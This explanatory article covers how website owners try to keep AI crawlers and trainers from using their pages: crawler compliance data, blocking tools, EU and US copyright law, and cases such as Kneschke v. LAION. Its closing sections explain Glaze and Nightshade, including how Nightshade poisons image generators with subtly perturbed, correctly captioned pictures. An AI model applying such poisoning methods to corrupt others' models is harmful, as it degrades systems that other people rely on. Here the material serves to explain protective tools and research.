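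TollBit counts every request for a disallowed address as a bypass, regardless of the operator's stated policy. OpenAI had already announced that ChatGPT-User might not follow robots.txt, so its bypasses show that sites' refusals failed, but not that OpenAI broke a promise. The figures also make little-known fetchers look better, because TollBit can record a bypass only if a site has disallowed the fetcher. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

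The dispute matters more as this kind of traffic grows. Training crawlers still produce 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, but their share is shrinking, according to the cybersecurity firm HUMAN Security in Fortune (2026). Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. Some of these agents use an ordinary browser, which makes them much harder to recognise in a log than a fetcher that identifies itself by name.

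### Why server logs mislead

A crawler sends its name in a field called the user agent, which its operator can set to anything. An unknown scraper may call itself Googlebot because many sites let Googlebot in. Kim and colleagues looked for impostors by checking which networks each bot's requests came from. If more than 90% came from one network, they treated requests from elsewhere as suspicious. They found such requests for 18 bots, though usually very few, such as 33 of the 9,103 requests that named Googlebot. The university's filters had probably blocked other impostors before they reached the logs.

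Operators can also hide the identity of a crawler that site owners would want to refuse. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of fetching pages under undeclared names from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. Chowdhury (2026) observes in *terms.txt* that robots.txt relies on visitors to identify themselves truthfully, whoever is right in that dispute. Any compliance rate for named bots therefore leaves out the scrapers with the most reason to hide.

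Caching can make an obedient crawler look disobedient. A company may fetch robots.txt once, store it, and share it among many machines. Logs then show individual machines requesting pages without requesting the file. Kim and colleagues found that 15 of 47 bots never requested robots.txt while it disallowed the whole site, but the researchers could not tell whether any had used a stored copy. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently checked the file at least once a week. If a photographer adds a refusal today, a crawler that checks infrequently may take longer than the usual 24 hours to read it.

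The AI visibility firm ScalePost tracked more than 50 publisher properties and counted about a billion requests in 30 days from the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Abu-Fadel reports that only 0.15% of these were for robots.txt, which is still about 1.5 million requests, or up to 1,000 a day for each property. The low percentage is easy to misread as neglect, because a crawler that fetches the file once and then reads thousands of permitted pages would produce a tiny percentage while obeying perfectly. To show disobedience, ScalePost would have to compare the pages fetched with the rules in force at the time.

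### Filtering by name and address

The simplest barrier is a rule on the web server. The server checks each request's user agent, the name the visiting software gives for itself, against a list. If a photographer has listed GPTBot, for example, the server sends it an error message instead of the requested portrait. Human readers see the site as usual. The rule stops any listed crawler that gives its real name, even one that ignores robots.txt, but a scraper that gives a browser's name gets through.

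The server can also check the network address a request came from. Several companies publish the addresses their crawlers use, so a request that claims to be from GPTBot but comes from an unlisted address is probably fake. Other companies publish none, and scrapers can switch addresses or use ones they share with ordinary people. A site that blocks a shared address also blocks the readers who use it.

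Many sites block crawlers without mentioning them in robots.txt, so surveys of robots.txt files miss many refusals. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues requested the 10,000 most popular sites with an ordinary browser name and then with two of Anthropic's crawler names. At least 1,433 sites refused the Anthropic names, and only 35 of those had explicit rules for them in robots.txt. Blocking has probably become more common since then. In SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, the share of AI bots' requests that received a "forbidden" response rose from 5.9% in January 2026 to 13.0% in November.

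Such rules also hinder archives and researchers. Another 1,487 of the popular sites refused the researchers' automated browser even when it gave an ordinary name. They would presumably also refuse a library that preserves web pages with similar software.

### Verification by a proxy network

Most site owners can't maintain lists of crawlers' names and addresses, so some leave the work to a company such as Cloudflare, which receives requests for more than 20% of web domains before they reach the site. Cloudflare compares each request with a directory of known bots, looks for signs of automation, and forwards it only if the owner's settings allow. This catches many scrapers that give false names, because Cloudflare sees the same software visiting many sites. However, readers whose browsers look unusual may have to pass a test. Owners also depend on a company that doesn't always explain what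 it blocks. Liu and colleagues had to find out by experiment which bots Cloudflare's button for blocking AI bots covered.

As with robots.txt, crawlers that serve both search and training pose a harder problem. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced on 1 July 2026 that Cloudflare would let every customer set separate rules for search, training and agents. It also announced new defaults for 15 September. On newly added domains, Cloudflare would block training crawlers and agents from pages with advertisements. Crawlers with several purposes would fall under the strictest rule that applied to any of those purposes, so a customer who blocked training would also have blocked Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot.

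Cloudflare softened the plan on the day it was due. Its *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced a way for sites to disallow training and remain in search, along with an "Accountable" designation and a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reports that the new setting still lets those companies' crawlers visit for search. Google and Apple already honoured training opt-outs, while Bing had yet to add support through robots.txt. PPC Land reports that other operators that combine search and training must give Cloudflare more information or lose access to sites that disallow training.

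Blaze Commerce's *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026* adds that the setting replaced the planned blocking defaults and that Cloudflare moved existing sites onto it. Cloudflare now blocks GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which only collect training data, on those sites. Googlebot still receives the page, and the owner relies on Google's promise not to train on it. An owner who distrusts that promise can block Googlebot, but must give up Google Search to do so.

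### Signatures, puzzles and decoys

Honest operators can use cryptographic signatures to prove that a crawler is theirs. Under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, an operator creates a pair of keys, publishes one on its own website and keeps the other secret. Its crawler signs each request with the secret key, and the site being crawled uses the published key to check the signature. An impostor without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature. The IETF's working group on the subject adopted the scheme as a draft standard on 1 September 2026.

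Readers would not have to do anything, but small archives would have to manage keys to sign their crawlers' requests, and a site that admitted only signed crawlers would exclude archives that didn't sign. The main limit, as Chowdhury explains, is that a signature can prove who declared a purpose but not that the declaration is true. A site also cannot make an anonymous scraper sign. It can only refuse unsigned requests, which would block ordinary readers too unless the site could recognise them another way.

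Other barriers increase the computation needed for scraping. In a proof-of-work challenge, the server sends the visitor's browser a random text, and the browser must find a number to go with it. When the text and number are put through a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable string of fixed length, the result must start with several zeros. The browser can only find such a number by guessing. If the result must start with four zeros and each digit has 16 possible values, the browser needs 16⁴ = 65,536 attempts on average, while the server needs one calculation to check the answer.

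A reader hardly notices a single computational puzzle, but a scraper that has to solve one for each of millions of pages needs a lot of computing time. The puzzles work best against low-budget mass scraping. A rich AI developer can pay for the computation, particularly if one solution opens many pages. People with old phones wait longest, and archive crawlers that can't run the puzzle are shut out. CAPTCHAs, which ask people to recognise pictures or distorted letters, have held up less well because AI now solves them easily, and they annoy human visitors.

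A site can also send suspected scrapers to decoy pages. Software fills these pages with meaningless text and links to more decoys, so a crawler that follows the links spends its time on useless pages. People rarely see the links. Generating the decoys uses some of the site's own capacity, and the crawlers of search engines or archives may follow the links too. A crawler that fetches only a fixed number of pages per site won't stay trapped, and decoys don't affect real pages it has already copied.

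### Logins, paywalls and payment per crawl

A login stops every visitor without an account, whatever name they give, though an account holder can still copy what they see. It is the strongest barrier here, but it also does the most harm to the site, since casual readers leave and search engines and archives can't see the page. The photographer can reasonably put her customers' proofs behind a password, but her portfolio needs to stay public so that new customers can find it. Some paywalls send the full article to every browser and then hide it with a script, so a crawler that doesn't run scripts receives all the text. A paywall protects the article only if the server withholds it until the reader has paid.

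Payment per crawl gives AI companies a third option besides free access and refusal. Cloudflare began testing this privately in July 2025. When an identified crawler requests a page, Cloudflare can respond with the code "402 Payment Required" and a price, and it handles the payment if the crawler's operator accepts. Readers pay nothing, and neither do scrapers that pass for readers, but a nonprofit archive could be charged the same as an AI company unless the site's owner exempts it. By July 2026 Cloudflare had begun to move towards paying publishers when their material appears in an answer, because the number of fetches is a poor measure of a page's value. Under either arrangement, only a contract can limit what the buyer does with the page afterwards.

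News publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to a study from Rutgers and Wharton cited by PPC Land.

Many artists can't use these barriers. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, recruited through professional networks and social media, so the sample may lean towards people already worried about AI. Over 97% wanted a way to block AI crawlers, yet 59% had never heard of robots.txt. The researchers also examined 1,182 artists' websites and found that more than 78% used one of eight hosting services. Only one of those, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt, and none of the artists using it had done so. Squarespace offered a switch against AI crawlers, which 17% of its artists had turned on. That share is far larger than Lawenda found among Squarespace sites in general, but well below the share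 of surveyed artists who said they would refuse AI crawlers. ArtStation and Carbonmade challenged all automated visitors on their customers' behalf.

### Routes that bypass the site

All these barriers control requests to the photographer's own site, so they don't affect copies in archives, in downloaded datasets or on other sites. Developers can also obtain pages from companies that crawl on behalf of others. One such company is Parallel, which provides web search for AI agents. Its crawler, ShapBot, rose from 0.3% of AI-bot requests in July 2026 to 6.5% in November, according to SEOmator. A site can refuse ShapBot because it identifies itself, but a scraper that hides its name may sell the page to a developer whose own crawler obeys every rule. Bannister pointed out this gap in the policy token.

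A growing share of Common Crawl's pages comes from domains where blocking is less common. European country domains made up 4.75% of its pages in 2009 and almost 30% in 2026, according to an analysis that Digiday reports.

Liu and colleagues counted 484 popular sites that removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to companies that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI, including Stack Exchange. Volunteers write the answers on Stack Exchange, but they had no robots.txt file of their own in which to block the crawler.

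### Ignoring robots.txt in United States law

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work. Under the statute, a measure does this if it ordinarily requires a visitor to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. A password is an obvious example. If robots.txt also counted, a company that ignored it could be liable for doing so, even if training on the pages were lawful.

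Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and PCMag, made this argument against OpenAI in an April 2025 lawsuit. Judge Sidney Stein of the federal district court in Manhattan dismissed the claim in December 2025, comparing robots.txt to a sign that asks visitors to keep off the grass. His reasoning fits how the file works, because a crawler needs no key or permission to fetch a disallowed page.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and it did not decide whether OpenAI infringed copyright by copying the articles. That depends largely on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In an infringement case, a line in robots.txt could at least help to show that a company knew the owner objected, and five of the artists in Liu and colleagues' survey hoped that a refusal could serve as evidence. For a claim under section 1201, a login or paywall that withholds the text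 fits the statute's definition much better, but it would also keep out readers the photographer wants.

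## The text and data mining opt-out in European Union law

In the European Union, a refusal in robots.txt can determine whether a company may legally copy a page. The EU's 2019 copyright directive (Directive 2019/790) permits copying for text and data mining (TDM) without rightsholders' consent, but lets them exclude their works from part of this permission. Lawyers call this opt-out a rights reservation.

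### Two exceptions to copyright

The directive defines TDM as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Copyright matters here because software usually has to copy a work before analysing it. The directive contains two exceptions for this copying:

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
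| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Access | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| Can a rightsholder refuse? | No, not even by contract | Yes, by expressly reserving the rights |
| How long the miner may keep copies | As long as research requires, including checks of the results, in secure storage | As long as the mining requires |

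Member states had until June 2021 to write these rules into national law. Germany put the research exception in section 60d of its copyright act and the general one in section 44b.

Suppose a company in the EU wants to use the photographer's portrait to train an image generator. Saving the file copies it, so the company needs her permission or an exception. Her page is open to everyone, so the access is lawful, but a copy from a pirate site would not qualify under Article 3 or Article 4. The company is not a research organisation, so it has to rely on Article 4 and check whether she has reserved her rights. If she has, it needs a licence; otherwise it may copy the portrait and keep the copy for as long as it needs it for mining. A university could copy the portrait for research even if she had reserved her rights.

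The directive sets no maximum period for keeping copies under Article 4. A developer that trains a new model every few months could argue that it always needs its old data.

A reservation must be express and made "in an appropriate manner". For works publicly available online, this means it must be machine-readable, and recital 18 of the directive gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples. (Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law but do not create duties of their own.) However, terms and conditions are usually written in ordinary prose, and courts disagree on whether they count as machine-readable under the directive.

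### Kneschke v. LAION

The leading case concerns the dataset LAION-5B. In the second half of 2021, LAION's software downloaded a preview of a picture by the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke from a picture agency's website, to check whether the picture matched its caption. The agency's terms forbade access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). Kneschke sued for an injunction.

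The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024. It treated LAION as a research organisation, against which a reservation has no effect. It also suggested, without having to decide the point, that the agency's terms were machine-readable because language models can process ordinary prose. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* notes that most lawyers disagreed at the time and favoured robots.txt and metadata.

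In December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal but disagreed with the lower court about the terms. In its view, a reservation is machine-readable only if software can interpret it well enough to exclude the work automatically. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes this as a requirement that the text be "machine-actionable". The court applied this standard to the technology available when LAION copied the picture. The terms banned bots, scraping and caching but did not mention text and data mining, so software would have had to infer that mining was also forbidden. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* reports that the court did not think machines could do this in 2021. The law firm Freshfields adds that a reservation need not name text and data mining if its wording covers the practice in substance.

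Kneschke lost this point partly because he bore part of the burden of proof. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that whoever copies a work must generally prove that no reservation exists, but if there is one, the rightsholder must prove that it was machine-readable when the work was copied. Kneschke argued that somebody could easily have written a program in 2021 to detect such reservations, but he made this argument too late for the court to consider it. The court did not decide whether developers might have to write such software themselves.

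Plain-language terms were therefore not enough for a copy made in late 2021, at least on the evidence Kneschke offered. The court did not say from what date they would be enough. Wolters Kluwer doubts that a court would reach the same result for a download in 2025. A company that sells a language model would struggle to persuade a judge that software cannot understand a ban on scraping.

But software must also find the ban. LAION argued on appeal that a machine has to locate a restriction, understand it and classify it without mistakes. The terms that apply to an image may be on a different site from the file, and better language models do not solve that problem. A photographer who has a choice would therefore be safer putting her refusal in robots.txt as well as in her terms.

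Courts elsewhere have not settled the matter either. An Amsterdam court held in late 2024 that automated systems must be able to detect and process a reservation in practice. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted a scraping ban stated on a publicly accessible web page. Wolters Kluwer points out that neither case involved AI training.

The Hamburg appeal court also ruled that a photographer can rely on a reservation made by a licensee, such as a picture agency, even if the licence is not exclusive. That could help photographers whose website builder opts out on their behalf, if the builder holds a licence to their pictures. The court did not decide what happens when the agency opts out but the photographer would have agreed, or when someone who reposted the picture without a licence opts out.

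The court's reasoning about harm is less convincing. EU law allows exceptions to copyright only if they do not unreasonably harm the rightsholder's legitimate interests, and the court found no such harm partly because Kneschke could have opted out. In 2021, however, the agency controlled the site's robots.txt file, and the metadata field that lets photographers prohibit AI training did not exist until 2023. Kneschke could have asked the agency to change the file or taken his pictures down, but he had no simple way to signal an opt-out himself.

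A reservation also does not prevent copying under the research exception. The court accepted LAION as a non-commercial research organisation although companies use its dataset, some of its members work for technology companies, and it received outside funding. A company would have needed "decisive influence" over LAION to change that. The photographer therefore cannot stop such an organisation from analysing her portrait and publishing a link to it. If a company later uses the link to download the portrait for commercial purposes, it makes a new copy, and her reservation applies to that copy. But the company would not learn of the reservation from the LAION-5B table or the usual download tool.

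Kneschke appealed again, to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. His lawyer argued that comparing a single picture with its caption is not data mining, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, stressed that the case concerned only the making of the dataset, regardless of whether anyone later trained a model on it. He added that the court must refer open questions of EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, as Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, expected a referral. The German court will announce its decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). If it refers the case, the parties may wait a long time for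 a final answer.

### The AI Act's duty on model providers

Under the directive alone, a photographer has to discover a breach and sue. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must, in particular, cover identifying and obeying reservations under Article 4 of the directive. Recital 105 explains that a provider needs the rightsholder's permission to mine a work whose rights have been reserved.

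Much training takes place outside the EU, where European copyright law does not normally apply. Recital 106 therefore says that any provider placing a model on the EU market should meet the duty wherever the copying happened. Otherwise a company could avoid European reservations by training in a country with weaker rules and still sell the model in Europe. But a recital cannot extend the law by itself, so a provider could argue that its policy must comply with EU copyright law and that copying in California does not breach that law. The counterargument is that Article 53 applies to everyone who sells such models in the EU and would achieve little if read this way.

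The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises these duties and has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and Wolters Kluwer notes that a model can also be withdrawn from the European market. But the Act does not give a photographer a claim of her own. If she sues for infringement in a national court, she must still show that the company copied her portrait. The summary of training data that providers must publish will rarely help her, because it lists only the most heavily scraped domains.

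In 2025 the Commission approved a voluntary Code of Practice that helps providers show compliance. In its copyright chapter, signatories promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt, and to follow later versions of that standard if the IETF shows that AI providers and rightsholders can implement them. This could commit every signatory to following Content-Usage, the line that the IETF's working group is developing. The Code does not oblige anyone to follow the policy token, which is still an individual's draft. However, a company that has announced it will read the token would have difficulty arguing in court that the token is not machine-readable.

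Providers can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025. They remain subject to Article 53 and are supervised by the AI Office, as the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* confirms, but they must demonstrate compliance in another way. The Code's commitment on robots.txt concerns crawlers, so it is poorly suited to datasets that a provider buys or downloads from someone else. Article 53 has no such limit, but the provider may have no record of what a site's robots.txt contained when the crawler that collected the data visited.

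### The search for an agreed list of protocols

Besides robots.txt, signatories promise to obey other "appropriate" machine-readable protocols. These can come from a European or international standards organisation, or from a list that developers and rightsholders generally agree on. The Commission began drawing up this list in December 2025 with a public consultation that ran until 9 January 2026. According to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025), a protocol should be state of the art, technically implementable and widely adopted by rightsholders in different creative sectors. The EU's Intellectual Property Office supports the process, and the Commission plans to review the list at least every two years.

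CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* reports that the consultation evaluated seven protocols and revealed strong disagreement. The Commission had hoped to reach agreement after two workshops, but the first, in June 2026, ended in dispute, and the Commission postponed the second. It has still not settled on a list of protocols. On 19 October, Creative Commons, the nonprofit known for its open licences, again named the lack of an agreed standard as a problem.

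Photographers and picture agencies want opt-out methods beyond robots.txt because a robots.txt file covers only one site, while their images appear on many. A photographer who licenses a portrait to ten magazines would have to rely on each magazine's robots.txt file. A statement in the image file, or a registry entry that can be matched to the image, could express her refusal on all ten sites. Rightsholders can also argue that a developer with the resources to process billions of pages is able to read a few more kinds of signal.

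*Copyright & AI* (2026), an article on a blog of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), presents the technology companies' case. It objects especially to TDMRep and to CAWG's statements about AI training, which it says the Commission is considering with particular attention. French publishers developed TDMRep in a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium, which has not adopted it as a standard. CCIA regards it as redundant and unworkable. CCIA also argues that people can alter statements embedded in files, that software routinely removes them, and that they cannot reliably show who owns a work. It fears that several incompatible opt-outs would raise costs for European developers and wants the IETF to improve robots.txt instead.

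The complaint about removal is weaker than CCIA suggests. A developer cannot obey metadata that has been removed from one copy of a portrait, but that does not justify ignoring it in a copy where it survives. The concern about ownership is stronger, because someone with no rights in a picture can still write a refusal into the file. The Commission's requirement of wide adoption may be even harder to meet, since TDMRep accounted for very few of the opt-outs that Lawenda counted.

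CCIA also objects that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops, leaving AI developers underrepresented. But SCL reports that the Commission invited signatories of the Code by default, so the developers with the most direct interest could take part themselves.

Delay harms rightsholders more than developers. Until there is a list, signatories need only follow robots.txt and any protocol that a standards organisation adopts. A developer that dislikes all seven candidates loses nothing by continuing to disagree, while photographers still lack a recognised signal for individual works. The IETF process has the same weakness. The second part of Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* warns that private companies may fill the gap with their own standards and charge for access to the open web.

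### The Szpunar opinion

All these arrangements rest on the assumption that AI training is a form of text and data mining. The Court of Justice may soon comment on this for the first time, in *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, alleges that Google trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on articles from the publisher's news sites and reproduced the articles in Gemini's answers. A court in Budapest referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

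Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges deliberate, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He considers the two training questions hypothetical because there is no evidence that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles, and he advises the Court not to answer them. In his view, training is also not an "online use" of a press publication, which is the use covered by the publishers' special right. For completeness, he adds that the TDM exception generally permits training on protected works (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EuGH-Gutachten* that access must still be lawful, which rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites.

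The opinion does not bind the Court, though the judges often follow such advice. Its remarks on training carry even less weight than the rest. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, warns that on hypothetical questions he sometimes offers only "a provisional view" and may refine it in later cases. If the judges accept that these questions are inadmissible, their ruling may not address training. The Court's next opportunity to do so would be the German reference, if it comes.

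National courts remain divided. The Hamburg appeal court thought the exception extends to training generative models, although it had to decide only about LAION's comparison of pictures and captions. A Munich court took a narrower view in a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. According to the editors' summary of LG München I's *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025* (2025), the exception covers copying to compile training data but not copying during training itself, which does more than prepare for mining. That judgment is under appeal. If the Munich view prevailed, a developer would need a licence for such copies even if nobody had opted out. Under Szpunar's view, the opt-out is the rightsholder's main protection, so it matters whether rightsholders can use it.

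Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, argues that publishers often cannot refuse the use of their articles. In the opinion, Advocate General Szpunar writes that he believes publishers have a strong bargaining position, because they can block scraping and chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. But he also notes that Google uses the same bots for its chatbot and its search engine, and that blocking them may affect how a site appears in search results. Schrepel concludes that a publisher that refuses risks losing most of its readers, while Google can base its answers on another publisher's articles. He counts 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source, and finds no reference to the five competition authorities that have examined this market.

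This criticism applies more to chatbot answers than to training. Google already lets publishers refuse training without leaving its search results, and it offers a separate opt-out from AI answers in search. But Google sets the terms of both options. The Code of Practice encourages, but does not require, signatories with search engines to make sure that a reservation does not harm a site's place in search.

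Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, consider the Hungarian court's questions muddled because they mix training with the retrieval of articles for answers. They warn that a hasty ruling could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by foreign multinationals without settling how creators should consent or be paid.

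### When a reservation comes too late

If the photographer first reserves her rights in December 2026, a company that copies the portrait from her site afterwards must respect the reservation. A company that copied it in 2024 acted lawfully if it met the other conditions of Article 4, and nothing in that article makes the earlier copy unlawful retroactively. The Hamburg appeal court's approach supports this reading, because the court judged the agency's terms by the technology available when LAION copied the picture.

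The law is less clear about what the company may do with its stored copy. If the company trains a new model in 2027, its software will load the file into memory again. The photographer could argue that this makes a new copy, which needs the exception afresh, so the reservation now blocks it. The company would answer that Article 4 lets it keep the portrait for mining, which would be pointless if it could not then mine it. The Hamburg ruling does not resolve this, since it concerned a single download. The photographer's argument fits the purpose of the opt-out better, but accepting it would mean developers had to check every stored item for new reservations before each training run.

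A reservation restricts copying a work for text and data mining. It does not restrict running a model that has already been trained, because running the model does not involve mining the work. Copyright could still apply to the model if its weights contain a copy of the work, but whether they do is disputed.

GEMA, which had declared a text and data mining reservation on its website, sued Suno, an American company whose models generate music. In LG München I's *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026), the court ordered Suno to stop storing in Germany five songs and the chorus of a sixth in the parameters of two existing model versions. It also ordered Suno to stop offering those versions there in a way that makes the songs available.

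The case nevertheless provides only weak support for late reservations. Suno had obtained the recordings by circumventing a technical protection on YouTube, so it was doubtful that its access was lawful, whatever GEMA had declared. GEMA also had evidence in the form of outputs that resembled the songs. Its staff and lawyers had obtained these by entering the original lyrics, in one case 176 times. A photographer whose portrait the model cannot reproduce would have no such evidence.

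Under the AI Act, providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with their duties. The Commission's guidelines do not require these providers to retrain a model or make it unlearn data if this is impossible for past training, or if recovering the necessary information would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must explain such cases openly. In effect, the Commission accepts that some opt-outs will apply only to later models.

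A reader raises a related problem in a comment on the second part of Wolters Kluwer's article. Most of the web was online before the opt-out rules existed, so it carries no machine-readable refusal. Owners can add one for future crawls if they still control their pages, but not if they have lost access to an old account or their pictures survive only on other people's sites.

### Proposals for reform

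On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution that calls the existing rules insufficient and asks for more transparency, easier licensing and fair payment. According to Euronews' *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training* (2026), it also calls for a European register that lists every copyrighted work used to train AI models and records whether the artist has opted out.

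In its reply, the European Commission says it is finishing a study of a narrower registry, which would record only reservations. Software would recognise works by digital fingerprints of their content, so a refusal could apply to copies on any site. Developers could use the registry to see which works to leave out, but a photographer could not use it to find out whether her portrait is already in a training dataset. Parliament's version would allow her to do so if developers disclosed what they had used. The Commission must also respect the Berne Convention, an international treaty that bars countries from making copyright depend on formalities such as registration. It therefore describes the registry as a complementary way to reserve rights, so an artist who never registers could still refuse by other means.

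The Commission is reviewing the directive and considering further measures on licensing and enforcement. Its autumn 2026 survey, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, covers generative AI and research, among other subjects. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), prepared for this consultation, supports an EU registry and a common standard for opt-outs. It also calls for a broader research exception, which would increase the number of uses a photographer cannot refuse.

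In December 2024 the United Kingdom's government proposed a similar opt-out rule, which would allow AI training unless rightsholders reserved their rights, and called this its preferred option. Only 3% of respondents to the consultation's online survey supported it, while 88% wanted developers to obtain licences in all cases. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. British law still permits copying for computational analysis only for non-commercial research, so a company that copies the portrait in Britain for commercial training generally needs the photographer's permission.

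Under an opt-in rule like this, a rights holder doesn't have to find the right opt-out signal, but developers can avoid the rule by training their models in another country. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the maker of Stable Diffusion in London but dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

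## Altering images and text so that training on them fails

The refusals described so far don't change the photographer's portrait, so anyone who copies it can train a model on it. She can also alter the portrait before publishing it, so that people see hardly any difference but a model trained on it learns something false. The alteration is in the pixels, so it usually remains when somebody reposts the picture. The two best-known tools for this, Glaze and Nightshade, come from the same group at the University of Chicago. Glaze is meant to stop a model from imitating one artist's style, while Nightshade is meant to damage models whose developers use pictures without permission. Other researchers have found ways around both.

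### What a generator learns from captioned pictures

In an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, a component called a feature extractor condenses each training picture into a shorter list of numbers, called features, which capture its content and style. The generator trains on these features instead of the pixels and learns to produce features that match a caption. A decoder then turns them into a picture. After training on enough pictures captioned "dragon", the generator produces features typical of dragons when given that word.

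To imitate a particular artist, people usually fine-tune a trained image generator on that artist's pictures, with the artist's name in each caption. According to *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), this takes about 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The generator learns to associate the name with the features those pictures share, so if the features are misleading, the imitation goes wrong.

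### Glaze: disguising a style

Glaze first picks a target style T that differs clearly from the artist's own. An existing style-transfer model repaints the artist's picture x in that style, for example as a Van Gogh oil painting, but keeps the subject and composition. Glaze then looks for a perturbation δ, a small change to the original picture, that gives it nearly the same features as the repainted one:

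```
minimise over δ:   Dist( Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T)) )
subject to:        |δ| < p
```

Here Ω(x, T) is the repainted picture, Φ is the feature extractor, and Dist measures how far apart two sets of features are. The second line limits the visible change, |δ|, to at most p, the perturbation budget. Glaze measures |δ| with LPIPS, which is meant to reflect how different two pictures look to people. In practice, Glaze applies a penalty whenever the change exceeds p and improves δ in 500 small steps. This took 1.2 minutes per picture on a graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

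The repainted picture helps Glaze focus its limited changes on style, because the original and the repainted picture show the same scene and their features differ mainly in style. Older tools for blocking face recognition shifted all of a picture's features, including those for objects and their positions, and so changed the style too little.

Shan and colleagues recruited artists through professional networks to judge the results. Of 1,156 artists, more than 92% were willing to post pictures altered with a budget of 0.05, and almost a third would have accepted 0.2, at which the changes are plainly visible. To test the protection, the researchers fine-tuned models on the work of four living artists, who supplied unpublished pictures, and of 195 historical ones. For 13 of these artists, participants saw four originals next to four imitations and rated how well Glaze had worked. For the living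 artists, 94.3% of participants rated the work as successfully protected with Glaze, compared with 4.6% without it.

The figure was still 87.2% when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were protected, and above 85% against the countermeasures the researchers tried. These ratings count an ugly imitation as a success for Glaze, even if it resembles the artist's style. That is reasonable if the worry is losing commissions, but it makes the figures a poor measure of how well Glaze hides a style.

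Glaze protects against fine-tuning on one artist's work. The Glaze team says on its website that it does little or nothing for styles that large models have already learned, such as impressionism or popular kinds of anime. Glaze also does not keep the photographer's portrait out of a large training dataset, and it is not designed to protect the sitter's face. Anti-DreamBooth, a similar tool from another group, is meant to prevent fake pictures of a particular person.

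### Nightshade: attacking a word

Nightshade attacks the connection a model learns between a word and its pictures. A crude way to do this is to publish pictures of cats with captions about dogs. A model trained on enough of them draws a cat when a user asks for a dog. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found that this method took 500 to 1,000 pictures per concept, and that software comparing captions with pictures caught most of them.

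Nightshade hides the mismatch by starting with a real picture of a dog and an accurate caption, then perturbing the picture until its features resemble those of a cat. The optimisation is much like Glaze's, except that the target is a typical picture of something else. A person who checks the pair still sees a dog and the word "dog". The tool also selects captions that focus on the chosen word and targets that are very typical of their kind, so all the poisoned pictures push the model's weights in the same direction. Ordinary pictures of dogs vary so much that their effects on the weights partly cancel out.

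A small number of altered pictures can be enough to spoil what a model learns about a concept, because they only have to outweigh the pictures tied to that concept, and most concepts appear in a small share of a dataset. Shan and colleagues counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B with 600 million pictures. More than 92% of the concepts each appeared with less than 0.04% of the pictures, or 240,000. "Dragon" appeared with 0.049%, and including closely related words raised its share to only 0.104%.

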